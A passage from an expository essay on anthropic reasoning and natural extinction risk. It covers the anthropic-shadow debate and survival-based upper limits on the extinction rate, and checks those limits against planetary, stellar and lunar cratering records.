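Philip Trammell, an economist, gave an example of such a disagreement in an online discussion of Thomas's paper. The chance of extinction at the end of each year is either 1/2 or 1/10, and the two are equally likely beforehand. There is one observer per year, and the world lasts at most three years. Someone alive in year 2 should give the higher risk a probability of 36% under SIA and 40% under SSA. If the world could last only two years, both figures would be 36%. The figures differ because year 3 is more likely to happen if the risk is low, and under SSA a longer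 future makes you less likely to be in year 2. Being in year 2 is therefore slightly weaker evidence for the low risk under SSA than under SIA.

One commenter on Taylor's post objected that the agreement can also fail in a large universe. Suppose 100 inhabited planets all have cold wars and share the same latent risk, and the reference class contains everyone. If the risk is high, 99 planets perish, and one billion of the 101 billion people who ever live do so after a cold war. If it is low, ten planets perish, and 90 billion of the 190 billion people live after a cold war. Someone who lives after a cold war should then favour low risk by about 48 to 1 under SSA and 90 to 1 under SIA, which puts the probability of high risk at about 2% under SSA and 1.1% under SIA.

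A gap of one percentage point would hardly matter to a risk analyst, but longer futures make it much wider. Suppose each surviving planet goes on to have 1,000 billion people after its cold war, and you know you are among the first billion of them. The odds under SSA then fall to about 1.1 to 1, while the odds under SIA stay at 90 to 1. So SSA doesn't always agree with the ordinary reading of a survival record.

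However, the disagreement exists before anyone has survived a cold war. In the first version with 100 planets, people who live before the cold wars should already favour high risk by 1.9 to 1 under SSA, because a high-risk universe has fewer later people they might have been. Surviving then multiplies the odds for low risk by 90, as it does under SIA. In the version with long futures, people start out favouring high risk by 82 to 1, and survival again multiplies the odds for low risk by 90. Survival keeps its full weight as evidence in both versions, but the doomsday argument offsets some of it in the first and nearly all of it in the second. Trammell reached a similar conclusion when another participant, Lukas Finnveden, presented him with a universe of two planets, and he thought it misleading to call the effect an anthropic shadow.

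Finnveden also described two conditions that remove the disagreement. One is a universe that contains both high-risk and low-risk planets, where the kind of planet you live on is no evidence of how many other people exist. The other is a reference class that includes a large population whose size doesn't depend on the hazard, like the hotel staff. Adding 10,000 billion such observers to the 100 planets in the first version moves the odds under SSA from 48:1 to 89:1. He concluded that SSA with a large reference class is unlikely to produce a significant shadow. He added that Jack and Jill should still agree under SSA if they use the same reference class and it treats them alike. Anyone who raises an estimate for this reason should expect Jill to raise hers too, even though no eruption on Earth could have prevented her from existing.

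### What it would take to keep the shadow

Survival and the observed frequency shift the estimate in opposite directions and cancel, so the correction is justified only if there is some reason to leave survival out. Crisford identified two possible reasons in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022).

The first is to treat your own existence as guaranteed whatever the rate of catastrophes, because you could never have observed your non-existence. In the comments on the post, Jonas Moss defended a version of this by distinguishing two likelihoods. The "bird's-eye" likelihood is the probability that k catastrophes occur in n periods and observers survive them all, as in the 2010 paper's series model. From the "worm's-eye view", survival is certain, so the likelihood is the probability of k catastrophes given that observers survived. Calculating it means dividing the bird's-eye likelihood by the chance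 of surviving n periods, (1 − P + PQ)^n, which changes the estimate because that chance depends on P. If there has been one eruption in 11 periods and one in ten eruptions is survivable, the bird's-eye likelihood is highest at P = 1/11 and the worm's-eye likelihood is highest at P = 1/2. These estimates differ by the disputed factor of 5.5, and the dispute is entirely about which likelihood to use.

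Moss at first accepted the implication that someone who has survived one round of Russian roulette has no information about how dangerous the gun is. Crisford replied that such a person should then be willing to swap guns before the next round, with terrible results. Moss agreed that it looked incoherent to assume survival when estimating the danger but not when deciding what to do next, and that this favoured the bird's-eye view. He remained uneasy about pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence. His original comment now opens with a note that he no longer endorses its arguments.

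Crisford's second candidate is a narrow reference class in a universe with very many inhabited planets. Suppose the class contains only observers who live exactly one million years into their planet's history. With enough planets, some observers will reach that date whether catastrophes are common or rare. If you are a random member of that class, you were certain to find yourself at that date, so being there is no evidence about the rate. The only evidence left is the number of catastrophes in your planet's past. Survivors' records contain fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, so it is right to correct the estimate upward.

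The same result follows from a rule that Trammell constructed to see what the shadow would require. Under this rule, one picks a time at random and then a world that has an observer at that time, keeping the original probabilities of the worlds. In his example with annual risks of 1/2 and 1/10, someone in year 2 would still give the higher risk a probability of 1/2. Trammell didn't think anyone endorsed this rule. He and Finnveden later agreed that one could describe it as SSA with a reference class that changes over time, and that the 2010 paper doesn't argue for such a class.

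"The same point in history" is also hard to define outside a toy model. The class has to include aliens, so the definition must apply to their histories too. Crisford asks whether we should compare ourselves with observers 4.5 billion years into their planet's development, 3.7 billion years into the development of life, or 100,000 years after the first observers with language. Each choice would lead to a different correction. Using such a class also means treating similar dangers differently. If the class contains everyone who lives after the invention of nuclear weapons and their first cold war, having survived that war is no evidence about the risk. Surviving a second cold war would be evidence in the ordinary way, because the class includes people who lived before it.

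Bostrom proposed a test for such cases in *Anthropic Bias*, eight years before he co-wrote the paper that named the shadow. He held that an anthropic argument is scientifically respectable if its conclusion doesn't depend much on the choice of reference class, and faulted the doomsday argument for relying on a very inclusive class. Crisford points out that the anthropic shadow fails the same test because it relies on a very exclusive class.

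The blogger Scott Alexander, who took part in the discussion of Thomas's paper, was less troubled by this because he saw odd assumptions about reference classes as unavoidable in such reasoning. He thought the shadow might still hold and be about as weird as the other anthropic paradoxes. Even if he is right, an analyst who multiplies the count of eruptions by 5.5 needs to defend the reference class that produces that number, and nobody in these exchanges did.

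### Known chances and unknown selves

Thomas tries to estimate chances without relying on SSA or SIA. He starts from the ordinary principle that if you know a coin has a chance p of landing heads, you should assign heads probability p. But you could apply this principle at two stages, and the results may conflict.

Suppose a fair coin decides how many people there will be, with ten after heads and 100 after tails. Jacob will exist either way. At first he knows these facts and knows that he is one of the people, but not which one. If he gives heads a probability of 1/2 at this stage, then learning "I am Jacob" makes heads ten times more likely relative to tails and raises its probability to 10/11, because he had a one in ten chance of being Jacob after heads and a one in 100 chance after tails. If he instead gives heads 1/2 once he knows who he is, he must have given it 1/11 before. His probability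 for heads therefore can't match the coin's known chance both before and after he learns who he is.

One way out is to treat Jacob's existence as evidence for the larger population, as SIA does. His credence can then start at 1/2 before he takes his own existence into account, drop to 1/11 when he does, and return to 1/2 when he learns his name. Thomas considers this unnecessary. He thinks people's credences should match the known chances in normal situations, when they know who they are. He would "let the chips fall where they may" for someone with no idea who, where or when they are.

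His reason is that our everyday use of chances should not depend on speculation about population. People assign a chance to a coin landing heads without first working out how many descendants would result. In the volcano case, this principle lets both Jack and Jill assign probability p to an eruption in each generation, given that P = p, even though eruptions affect how many people ever live. The ordinary estimate follows. Alexander asked whether this was the same as SIA, and Trammell answered that it wasn't, since SSA and SIA treat the evidence from survival alike.

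Thomas expects this principle to be one of the controversial steps in his paper. A convinced supporter of SSA will reject it because it rules out the doomsday argument from the start. But it seems easier to accept than the alternative, in which the first two humans can be nearly certain how a fair coin will land. An analyst who adopts it can also estimate an eruption rate without first working out how many aliens there are.

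### Testing the rules by what people would do

Crisford also applies the lesson of the two guns to planets. If we knew that one of two planets in the solar system had catastrophes far more often, but not which one, we would have to decide whether to stay on the planet where we evolved, which has a quiet past. Someone who disregarded that past as a product of selection might move to the more dangerous planet.

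The essay *datasets that change the odds you exist*, which also uses a game with a revolver, concludes that such questions only appear to be about the possibility that you don't exist.

Will Howard described a game in which survival does seem to mislead. Jack draws balls from a jar, replacing each one, and a red ball means extinction. After many rounds he must either draw once more or accept a fixed 10% chance of extinction. Everyone who reaches this choice has seen no red balls, so they will all conclude that red is rare and draw again, even if the jar holds many red balls. Jill watches practice draws that can't kill her, so she may see red balls and choose differently. Howard argued that Jack should therefore rely on his prior and disregard his record of safe draws.

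A numerical example gives the opposite result. Suppose a draw kills with probability 1% in half of a million games and 29% in the other half, for an average initial risk of 15%. After ten rounds, about 452,000 low-risk players and 16,000 high-risk players are left. If they all draw again, about 9,200 die. If they all take the fixed 10% risk because they distrust their records, about 46,800 die. Drawing is a mistake for the high-risk players, but there are too few of them to justify the safer-looking option for everyone. After an exchange with Finnveden, Howard simulated his game, found that ordinary updating gave Jack the best strategy too, and withdrew the objection.

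These games are about which policy to follow, but in 2023 Christopher King made an argument about the beliefs themselves. In his game, a coin either always lands on "zero" or is fair, with equal probability. If it lands on "one", you die and the game ends. Before each flip you state a probability p that it will land on "one", and your friend Timmy receives cookies based on your accuracy, whether or not you live. He gets 1,000 × (1 − p²) if the result is "zero" and 1,000 × (1 − (1 − p)²) if it is "one". With this formula, the best policy is to state your true probability.

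Suppose the first seven flips all land on "zero". If survival is no evidence, the coin is still as likely to be fair as not, and you should state 1/4 for the next flip. By ordinary updating, the seven zeros favour the safe coin by 128 to 1, so the probability that the coin is fair is 1/129 and you should state 1/258. If you plan your answer before the game begins, stating 1/258 at this point also gets Timmy the most cookies on average. Planning to state 1/4 would get him about 30 fewer cookies on average on that flip alone.

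King calls the anthropic shadow reflectively inconsistent, meaning that someone who reasons with it would choose in advance to stop doing so. He generalises the point by imagining that, instead of dying, you continue to exist but can do nothing. If every outcome keeps the same value, the best plan for the living must also stay the same. You never stop existing in the imagined version, so the plan can't include an adjustment for the dead observing nothing.

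The argument needs someone who can make a plan before the danger starts. King could not have done this for the Cold War, which took place before he was born, and nobody could have done it before Earth's first great eruption. King admits that there is strictly no inconsistency when nobody existed beforehand to reflect, but says it would be very strange if the risks had changed when he was born. That seems reasonable, but it is an appeal to simplicity and weaker than the result for the coin. A defender could accept ordinary updating for every danger since human planning began and apply the anthropic shadow correction only to older ones. This would be consistent, but it would mean correcting the record of older eruptions and not that of later eruptions of the same kind.

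### Why we live on a habitable planet

Alexander raised a different objection to Thomas's argument. Perhaps 99.9% of planets can't support life, yet we live on one that does. Most people explain this by a selection effect, since nobody could live on the others. He asked why, if selection can make conditions that favour life look more common than they are, it can't also make deadly events look rarer.

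Trammell replied that our long survival is evidence that this planet has few deadly eruptions, just as it is evidence that the planet has a suitable atmosphere. The longer life lasts here, the more confident we can be that the planet is friendly to life and that life hasn't just been lucky. We would still be wrong to infer that other planets are equally hospitable.

An example with a million planets on which life has begun illustrates his answer. Life has a 50% chance of surviving each period on 999,000 of them and a 99% chance on the other 1,000.

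| Periods | Hostile planets that still have life | Friendly planets that still have life | Share that are friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31,219 | 951 | 3% |
| 10 | 976 | 904 | 48% |
| 20 | 1 | 818 | 99.9% |

After five periods, a typical planet that still has life is a hostile one that has been lucky so far and will probably lose its life soon. After 20, the inhabitants of a living planet can be confident that theirs isn't hostile, even though 99.9% of the original planets were. Selection explains why everyone who asks the question lives on a planet with life. But hostile planets are still less likely than the others to keep life for 20 periods, so the inhabitants can learn from having survived that long.

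Crisford uses the objection to argue against the shadow. We usually explain our luck in having a habitable planet by saying that there are so many planets that some were bound to be suitable. Some physicists similarly explain the apparent fine-tuning of the constants of nature by proposing a very large number of universes. Both explanations depend on the assumption that our existence would otherwise be surprising. If our existence were guaranteed, as the first route to the shadow requires, a single planet or universe would explain it equally well. This argument won't persuade everybody, since Moss, for one, was not sure that fine-tuning is evidence for many universes.

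*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) considers a related objection to the claim that the existence of life supports a physical theory with many actual histories. According to the objection, finding life can't be evidence for anything, because we could only have found ourselves in a history with life. The paper accepts that this selection effect explains why we shouldn't expect to observe a lifeless world, but denies that it settles how probable life was under each theory. It also acknowledges that its argument works only for those who reject the view that life should be part of the background information from the beginning.

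## Turning a record of survival into an upper limit on the extinction rate

If survival is ordinary evidence, a species that has lasted a long time probably does not face a high risk of extinction each year. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of our species to limit the chance of human extinction from all natural causes together. Our ancestors had to survive unknown hazards as well as known ones, so the limit covers both without a separate estimate for each hazard. Adding up the known hazards would leave out any that nobody has thought of, and the estimate for each known one is very uncertain.

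### From the age of the species to a limit

The first step is to choose when the record begins. Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, which the paper rounds up to 200,000. Fossils from Morocco are about 315,000 years old, though their skull shape may be more primitive. Our ancestors separated from those of the Neanderthals roughly 588,000 years ago, and the genus *Homo* is about two million years old.

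The next step is to assume that the annual chance of extinction is a constant, μ. Studies of how long groups of species last in the fossil record suggest that this is a reasonable approximation. The likelihood of μ, given that we have survived t years, is then e^(−μt). It is highest when μ is zero, so survival alone can set an upper limit but not a lower one. Survival is also weak evidence for one low rate over another. A species has an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years at a rate of one in a million per year, and a 99.98% chance at one in a billion.

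Finally, one decides how small a likelihood r to tolerate and solves e^(−μt) = r, which gives μ = ln(1/r)/t. If r is one in a million, ln(1/r) is 13.8. Dividing by 200,000 years gives 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 per year. If r is one in ten, the limit is about 1 in 87,000. (Strictly, the paper compares each rate with a baseline of one in 100 million per year, but the likelihood of that rate is so close to 1 that it makes no practical difference.)

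| Start of the record | Length in years | Limit per year, r = one in ten | Limit per year, r = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century, the two limits in the first row come to about 0.1% and 0.7%.

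The limits in the last row are the tightest, but they apply to the extinction of the whole genus, which is less likely than the extinction of a single species. *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals all died out while the genus survived. The limits in the first two rows are therefore safer to use for *Homo sapiens*.

### Where the prior comes in

A relative likelihood of one in a million means that our survival would be a million times less probable at the limit than at a rate close to zero. It doesn't mean there is a one-in-a-million chance that the true rate is above the limit, because that probability also depends on a prior. Thomas notes that someone whose prior strongly favoured high rates could still believe the true rate is above the limit.

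Suppose the extinction rate is either at the upper limit or near zero. If the limit is 1 in 14,000, someone would need to have favoured it by a million to one beforehand to consider the two rates equally likely after 200,000 years of survival. Hardly anyone has grounds for such a strong prior. If the limit is 1 in 87,000, a prior of ten to one would be enough, which is not outlandish.

The prior also matters when μ could have any value. If all rates were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the true rate exceeds 1 in 87,000 is 10% after 200,000 years of survival. If instead every tenfold range from one in 100 million upwards was equally probable, that probability is about 0.6%. Neither prior is obviously right. But with either one, the probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 14,000 is at most one in a million. An analyst can therefore use the stricter test without arguing much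 about priors, but needs to state a prior when calling a rate below 1 in 87,000 "likely".

An upper limit is also different from a best estimate. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses a rule that estimates the chance of failure per period as 1/(3n) after n periods without a failure. For 200,000 years, this gives one in 600,000 per year, well below either upper limit for *Homo sapiens*. This estimate also depends on assumptions that can't be drawn from the survival record.

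### How long a species takes to study its past

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that selection might make their upper limits too low. If a species needs a long time to develop language, writing and science, then anyone able to date fossils must belong to an old species, whatever the extinction rate. They define "observerhood" as the ability to collect and analyse reliable data on how long one's species has survived, and they point out that a machine could also meet this definition.

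Let T be the lifespan of the species and S the time it takes to reach observerhood. The authors replace the ordinary likelihood with an adjusted one,

P(T > t | T > S, μ),

which is the chance that a species lasts at least t years, given that it becomes an observer before it dies out. They calculate this under four models of S:

1. Observerhood depends on a single chance step with a constant rate θ, such as a mutation that made complex language possible.
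2. It depends on a single step that becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows.
3. It takes several chance steps in sequence, such as the development of tools, culture and language.
4. It takes a fixed time τ, with no element of chance.

In the first model, the adjusted likelihood is

(1 + μ/θ) × e^(−μt) − (μ/θ) × e^(−(μ + θ)t).

If the step happens quickly, so that θ is large, this is almost the same as the original e^(−μt). If the step is extremely slow, it approaches (1 + μt) × e^(−μt). The extra factor of 1 + μt loosens the limits only moderately. For a record of 200,000 years, the limit at one in ten goes from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 51,000, and the limit at one in a million goes from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. Slowing the step further has no effect, even if it would take billions of years on average.

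If the extinction rate is high, most species that become observers do so early, even when the step to becoming observers is slow. Suppose species last 1,000 years on average and the step would take a million years on average. Out of a million species, about 999 will become observers, after about 1,000 years on average, and the rest will die out first. A typical observer will therefore find a past of about 1,000 years, so someone who finds a past of 200,000 years still has strong evidence against such a high rate.

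The second and third models give similar results if they differ only slightly from the first. With two steps, or with a single step whose rate rises in proportion to time, the typical observer in this example finds a past of about 2,000 years. The bias grows as observers become less likely to exist early on.

In the fourth model, early observerhood is impossible, so the adjusted likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)) and only the years after observerhood begins count as evidence. If τ is 195,000 years, only 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record count, and the limit at one in a million rises from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 360 per year. If τ is the full 200,000 years, the adjusted likelihood is 1 for every rate, so there is no upper limit.

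Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because chance plays some part in nearly all biological and cultural change. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, a species has only about one chance in 485 million of lasting 200,000 years. (The paper gives one in 200 million.) Using the model to explain our long past at that rate means accepting that we were extraordinarily lucky to survive, while assuming that no species could be similarly lucky and develop faster. At the same rate, 37% of species last 10,000 years. If just one species in 100 million could produce observers by then, most observers would belong to young species, and our long past would again be evidence against the rate.

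Models with many steps, or with a steeply rising rate, come close to assuming that species take a fixed time to reach observerhood. The authors worked out how steep the rise would have to be for observers to expect a past of about 200,000 years when the extinction rate is 1 in 14,000. At that steepness, fewer than one in a trillion of the species that reached observerhood would do so in their first 10,000 years. The authors consider this far too confident.

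Symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there are signs of both in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. Some groups were therefore more than 100,000 years ahead of others, which is evidence against a rigid timetable for modern behaviour. It is less direct evidence about science, which appeared much later everywhere.

### The evidence from having become observers

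Thomas thinks the original limits were right and needed no adjustment. The adjusted likelihood takes it as given that humans would become observers before dying out. But we learned this, and it is evidence for a low extinction rate because it is less probable at a high one. The adjusted likelihood also leaves out the fact that humans have already become observers, since it includes species that are alive after t years but will become observers only later.

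The full evidence is that the species has lasted at least t years and reached observerhood within that time. Its likelihood is

P(T ≥ t and S ≤ t | μ) = P(S ≤ t | T ≥ t, μ) × P(T ≥ t | μ) = F(t) × e^(−μt),

where F(t) is the chance that a species still alive after t years has become an observer by then. All four models assume that F(t) doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels, as the chance of surviving past eruptions did for Jack. What remains is e^(−μt), so the original limits return whichever model is correct.

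The fixed-time model shows where the adjusted likelihood loses information. A species reaches observerhood in that model with probability e^(−μτ), and multiplying the adjusted likelihood by this probability gives

e^(−μ(t − τ)) × e^(−μτ) = e^(−μt).

Suppose τ and t are both 200,000 years, and a billion species face an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year while another billion face a rate of 1 in a million. About two species in the first group will reach observerhood, compared with 819 million in the second. All of them will find a past of 200,000 years, so the length of that past can't help them choose between the rates. But nearly all of them are in the second group, so nearly all will be right to believe in the lower rate. Ignoring this difference in numbers is the base-rate neglect that Thomas finds in the 2010 argument.

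Thomas adds that we discover a long period of development through fossils and evolutionary biology. If we learned from these that observers need 200,000 years to appear, we would also learn that our ancestors had survived that long, which is evidence for a low extinction rate.

This argument fails if the extinction rate affects how quickly observers appear, as it would if a harsher environment sped up the evolution of intelligence. If humans were ten times as likely to have become observers by now at a high extinction rate as at a low one, the limit at one in a million would loosen from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,400. So even a strong effect of this kind would make little difference to the stricter limit.

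Anyone who insists that our being observers is background information can still prefer the adjusted likelihood. In the single-step model, that choice also changes the stricter limit only slightly. The choice matters a great deal if observers take a nearly fixed time to emerge, and the 2019 paper's defence of the limit then depends on whether such a timetable is plausible. Thomas's argument makes that question irrelevant, which is a considerable advantage because so little is known about it.

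### Checks against other species and known hazards

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their limits with several other kinds of evidence, including extinction records for other mammals. These records are less vulnerable to selection bias because the extinction of another mammal millions of years ago has little to do with whether humans are here to study it.

The highest cited median estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. Other fossil estimates are lower, including 0.4 for mammals since the dinosaurs died out. One estimate from DNA is only 0.023, though some researchers criticize such methods. All these mammal rates are well below the two limits based on 200,000 years of survival, which are about 12 and 69 in the same units. But the highest rate is above the limit of 1.2 from the two-million-year record of *Homo*, the rate at which the chance of surviving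 that long would be one in ten. The comparison therefore supports the looser limits better than the tightest one.

The survival times of other hominins, our extinct close relatives, are also consistent with these limits. Half of hominin species lasted longer than about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction rate was constant, the longer figure implies a rate of about one in 1.4 million per year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, so our own survival for 200,000 years is not exceptional. Our ancestors may have helped drive some of these species to extinction, in which case the rate from natural causes alone was lower.

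The limits would be wrong if some event that always kills everyone happened more often than they allow. The paper therefore collects estimates for particular hazards. For vacuum decay, it uses Tegmark and Bostrom's separate limit. The estimates for the other hazards are listed below.

| Hazard | Average time between events |
|---|---|
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres | 17,000 or 1.1 million years, in different studies |
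| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years |
| Flood basalt eruption | 32 million years |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million years |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years |

Only the shorter estimate for large eruptions, one in 17,000 years, comes close to the stricter limit of 1 in 14,000 per year. The paper describes it as exceeding that limit, but it is slightly lower. It is about five times the looser limit of 1 in 87,000. This would be a contradiction only if such eruptions usually killed everyone, and there is good evidence that they do not. Besides Toba, Baum lists three eruptions in the last 100,000 years that were at or slightly above the threshold for a super-eruption. If each of the four had had a 90% chance of killing all humans, as in the toy model of Toba, the chance of surviving them all would have been 1 in 10,000.

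The evidence about Toba has also become less alarming. Toba erupted about ten times the material needed to count as a super-eruption, and early climate models suggested that it cooled the world by 8 to 17°C. Baum cites more recent modelling that puts the cooling at less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where humans lived. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most other great apes show no population crash at the time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take this as evidence that our survival was not very improbable, because an eruption that nearly killed all humans should have left clearer signs in other species.

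Mass extinctions are rarer still. There have been five major ones and 13 lesser ones in the last 541 million years, an average of one every 30 million years. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that geologists have linked to some of these extinctions, happen about as often. The known natural events that seem most capable of killing everyone are therefore much too rare to conflict with any of the limits.

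### Hazards that have changed

All these limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. If the extinction rate varied over time, the calculation limits its average over the whole record, and the present rate may be higher. Suppose a danger appeared 1,000 years ago and has since had one chance in 1,000 each year of ending humanity. That rate is more than 14 times the stricter limit, but humans would still have had a 37% chance of surviving until now. The 199,000 years before the danger appeared contain no evidence about it. For this reason, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude climate change caused by humans, biological weapons and nuclear war, although they suspect that nuclear war alone carries a higher risk than their limits allow.

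Natural hazards can also become more dangerous as the way people live changes. Baum stresses that a solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 would have done almost no harm before the industrial revolution, but today it could damage power networks and satellites. He also documents seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space prompted a military reaction, which raises the possibility that someone will mistake a small, harmless impact for a nuclear attack. Such impacts may be no more common than they were in the Stone Age, but the risk of a nuclear response to them is new.

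Baum is also concerned about the collapse of civilization, for which 200,000 years of human survival is the wrong record. Civilization in any form is only about 10,000 years old. If one treats all of it as a single system that has never collapsed, the same formula gives a weaker limit of about 1 in 4,300 per year at a relative likelihood of one in ten. Modern global civilization is much younger, so its record allows far higher rates.

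Modern conditions may have changed the risk of extinction from pandemics. In *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, Manheim (2018) argued that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. Earlier analysts had inferred that such pandemics must be rare because the record contains almost none. Manheim objected that this inference ignored selection biases in the record and changes in the risk over time. Thomas's argument rebuts the objection about selection bias only as far as it concerns the anthropic shadow, and it doesn't address the objection about changing risk.

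Part of Manheim's argument, as Baum summarises it, is that a very deadly disease might once have killed only one isolated group of people, leaving no clear trace for archaeologists. With global travel, the same disease could now spread around the world and might threaten everyone. If such a disease had emerged once every 1,000 years, it would have wiped out 200 groups in 200,000 years, but the species would have survived and nobody today would know about the outbreaks. The age of our species would then be no evidence against a risk today as high as 1 in 1,000 per year. Factory farms may also create new opportunities for animal diseases to infect people.

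Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern travel might raise the risk from natural disease, but use their limits to show how large the increase would have to be. For the risk to reach 1 in 1,000 per year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied it by at least 14, or by 870 under the tightest limit. Toby Ord, one of those colleagues, made a similar argument in a passage quoted by *Exaggerating the risks*, an essay critical of his estimates. He conceded that it was hard to know whether modern changes had raised or lowered the risk, and that the powerful argument for a tiny risk no longer applied. But he wrote that if the fossil record implies a risk below one in 2,000 per century, the risk would have to be at least 20 times higher to reach 1%, which he thought unlikely.

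How likely a twentyfold increase is depends on why the risk used to be low. If suitable pathogens were rare, modern travel would have to be remarkably harmful to raise the risk that much. If they were common but distance kept them from spreading, connecting the world could raise the risk by any factor, as in the example of the 200 isolated groups. Other changes should reduce the risk, since medicine and public health have improved and a large population spread across the world is harder to eliminate than a small one in a single region.

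Diseases may have changed less than people used to think. Houldcroft (2023), in *Infectious disease in the Pleistocene*, criticises the traditional view that hunter-gatherers were generally healthy and that serious infectious disease began with farming. That view relied too heavily on skeletons, since many infections leave no marks on bone. If our ancestors faced diseases similar to ours, their survival is better evidence about today's pathogens, though still weak evidence about what those pathogens could do now that people travel by air.

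Published estimates of the risk of extinction from natural pandemics are nevertheless low. According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median probability of 0.05% before 2100. Ord's estimate is 0.01% per century for a slightly broader category that includes permanent loss of human potential. Both are below the limit of about 0.1% per century from the 200,000-year record, so they allow only a small chance that modern conditions have made the danger much worse.

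Records of recent pandemics can be better evidence of present conditions, but only for smaller disasters. A study reported in Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* estimated the chance of a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza at 0.3% to 1.9% per year, and found that the risk of intense outbreaks was growing. Baum cites another estimate, a 1.6% chance per year of a pandemic that kills at least 0.1% of the world's population. At that rate, about one such pandemic in 230 would have to kill everyone for the extinction risk to reach 1 in 14,000 per year. Biologists and public health experts would have to judge whether even that fraction is too high, based on how pathogens spread and how people respond to them now.

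## Using records that do not depend on our own survival

The age of our species limits the extinction rate only if we accept our survival as evidence. An analyst who doubts this can look for places where the same catastrophe could have happened and still left people on Earth to discover it. Tegmark and Bostrom propose using only objects whose destruction would not yet have affected life here. The analyst is then in the position of Jill on Mars, who would have been alive to see a fatal eruption on Earth.

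### Planets and stars that could have perished without us

Suppose planets occasionally collapse into black holes or lumps of strange matter. Astronomers would notice a collapsed planet because it would keep its mass and still pull on its neighbours. We can estimate the risk without counting Earth's own survival, because the other seven planets in the solar system are all intact after 4.6 billion years. Together they provide about 32 billion planet-years without a collapse. If each planet collapsed more often than once in about 11 billion years on average, the chance of all seven surviving this long would be below 5%.

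Tegmark and Bostrom point out that the rule fails if the other planets could not have been destroyed without Earth being destroyed too. A common cause might destroy all the planets at once, or a collapsing planet might emit particles that then destroy Earth. In either case nobody could observe that another planet was missing, so the survival of the seven planets would be no better evidence than the survival of Earth alone.

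More distant objects make this loophole smaller. Astronomers have watched planets of other stars pass in front of their star and dim its light. A planet that had collapsed into a black hole would be far too small to do this, so these planets have not collapsed. However, a survey that finds planets only by this dimming would miss any that had collapsed. Planets that astronomers first detect through the wobble they cause in their star are better evidence, because a collapsed planet would cause the same wobble.

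Old stars are even better evidence than old planets, because a star would capture the dangerous particles more easily. If stars lasted only a billion years on average before something destroyed them, one in 22,000 would reach ten billion years. Yet stars of that age are common. *Beyond the Drake Equation* (2023) gives the example of Kepler-444, which is about 11.2 billion years old and still has five planets.

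Other planetary systems can also show whether ours is unusually quiet. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* cites observations of Tau Ceti, a nearby star similar to the Sun but about twice as old. Its debris disk may contain 1.2 Earth masses of colliding bodies up to ten kilometres across, compared with 0.1 in the corresponding belt of the solar system. A planet like Earth there would probably suffer many more impacts, but one such star isn't enough to tell which system is more typical.

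### What the Moon has recorded

The nearest independent record of asteroid impacts is on the Moon. An asteroid large enough to sterilize Earth could have hit the Moon instead and left a crater for us to find. Earth's own record is poor. According to *The inner solar system cratering record and the evolution of impactor populations* (2014), seafloor spreading has destroyed about 60% of the surface within the last 200 million years, and geologists have confirmed only about 180 impact structures.

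*Bayesian time series analysis of terrestrial impact cratering* (2011) found that, among craters more than five kilometres wide formed in the past 250 million years, older ones are scarcer. We can't tell from Earth's craters alone whether fewer asteroids struck in the past or erosion has removed more of the older craters.

Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues (2019), in *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic*, used the Moon to separate the two explanations. A large impact there throws out boulders, which stay warm through the lunar night and break down over about a billion years. The team used orbital measurements of this warmth around 111 craters at least ten kilometres wide to estimate the craters' ages, calibrating the estimates with nine craters whose ages were already known.

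The lunar craters alone suggest that the impact rate rose by a factor of 2.1 at some time between 220 and 770 million years ago. The team then added 38 craters on Earth at least 20 kilometres wide, which showed a similar pattern. The combined data suggest that the rate rose by a factor of 2.6, most probably 290 million years ago. If so, Earth has few craters from between 290 and 650 million years ago because fewer asteroids struck then. Volcanic pipes one to two kilometres deep have survived in many of the same regions, which also suggests that erosion there was modest.

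The combined figure is more precise than the Moon's alone, but it depends partly on Earth's record. Its 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 4.7, compared with 1.4 to 20.6 for the Moon alone. The Moon's interval is the better one to use if Earth's record may be biased, but it hardly limits how large the increase could be.

Earth has almost no craters older than 650 million years, probably because glaciers scraped kilometres of rock off the continents. *An 800-Million-Year-Old Impact Shower on the Terrestrial Planets* (Bottke, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2026) uses the Moon to study earlier impacts. It starts with a survey by Terada and colleagues of 59 lunar craters at least 20 kilometres wide, dated by counting the smaller craters on top of them. Seven have estimated ages between 760 and 820 million years, including the 93-kilometre-wide Copernicus. The ages of 118 glass beads from Apollo soil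 samples also peak at about that time.

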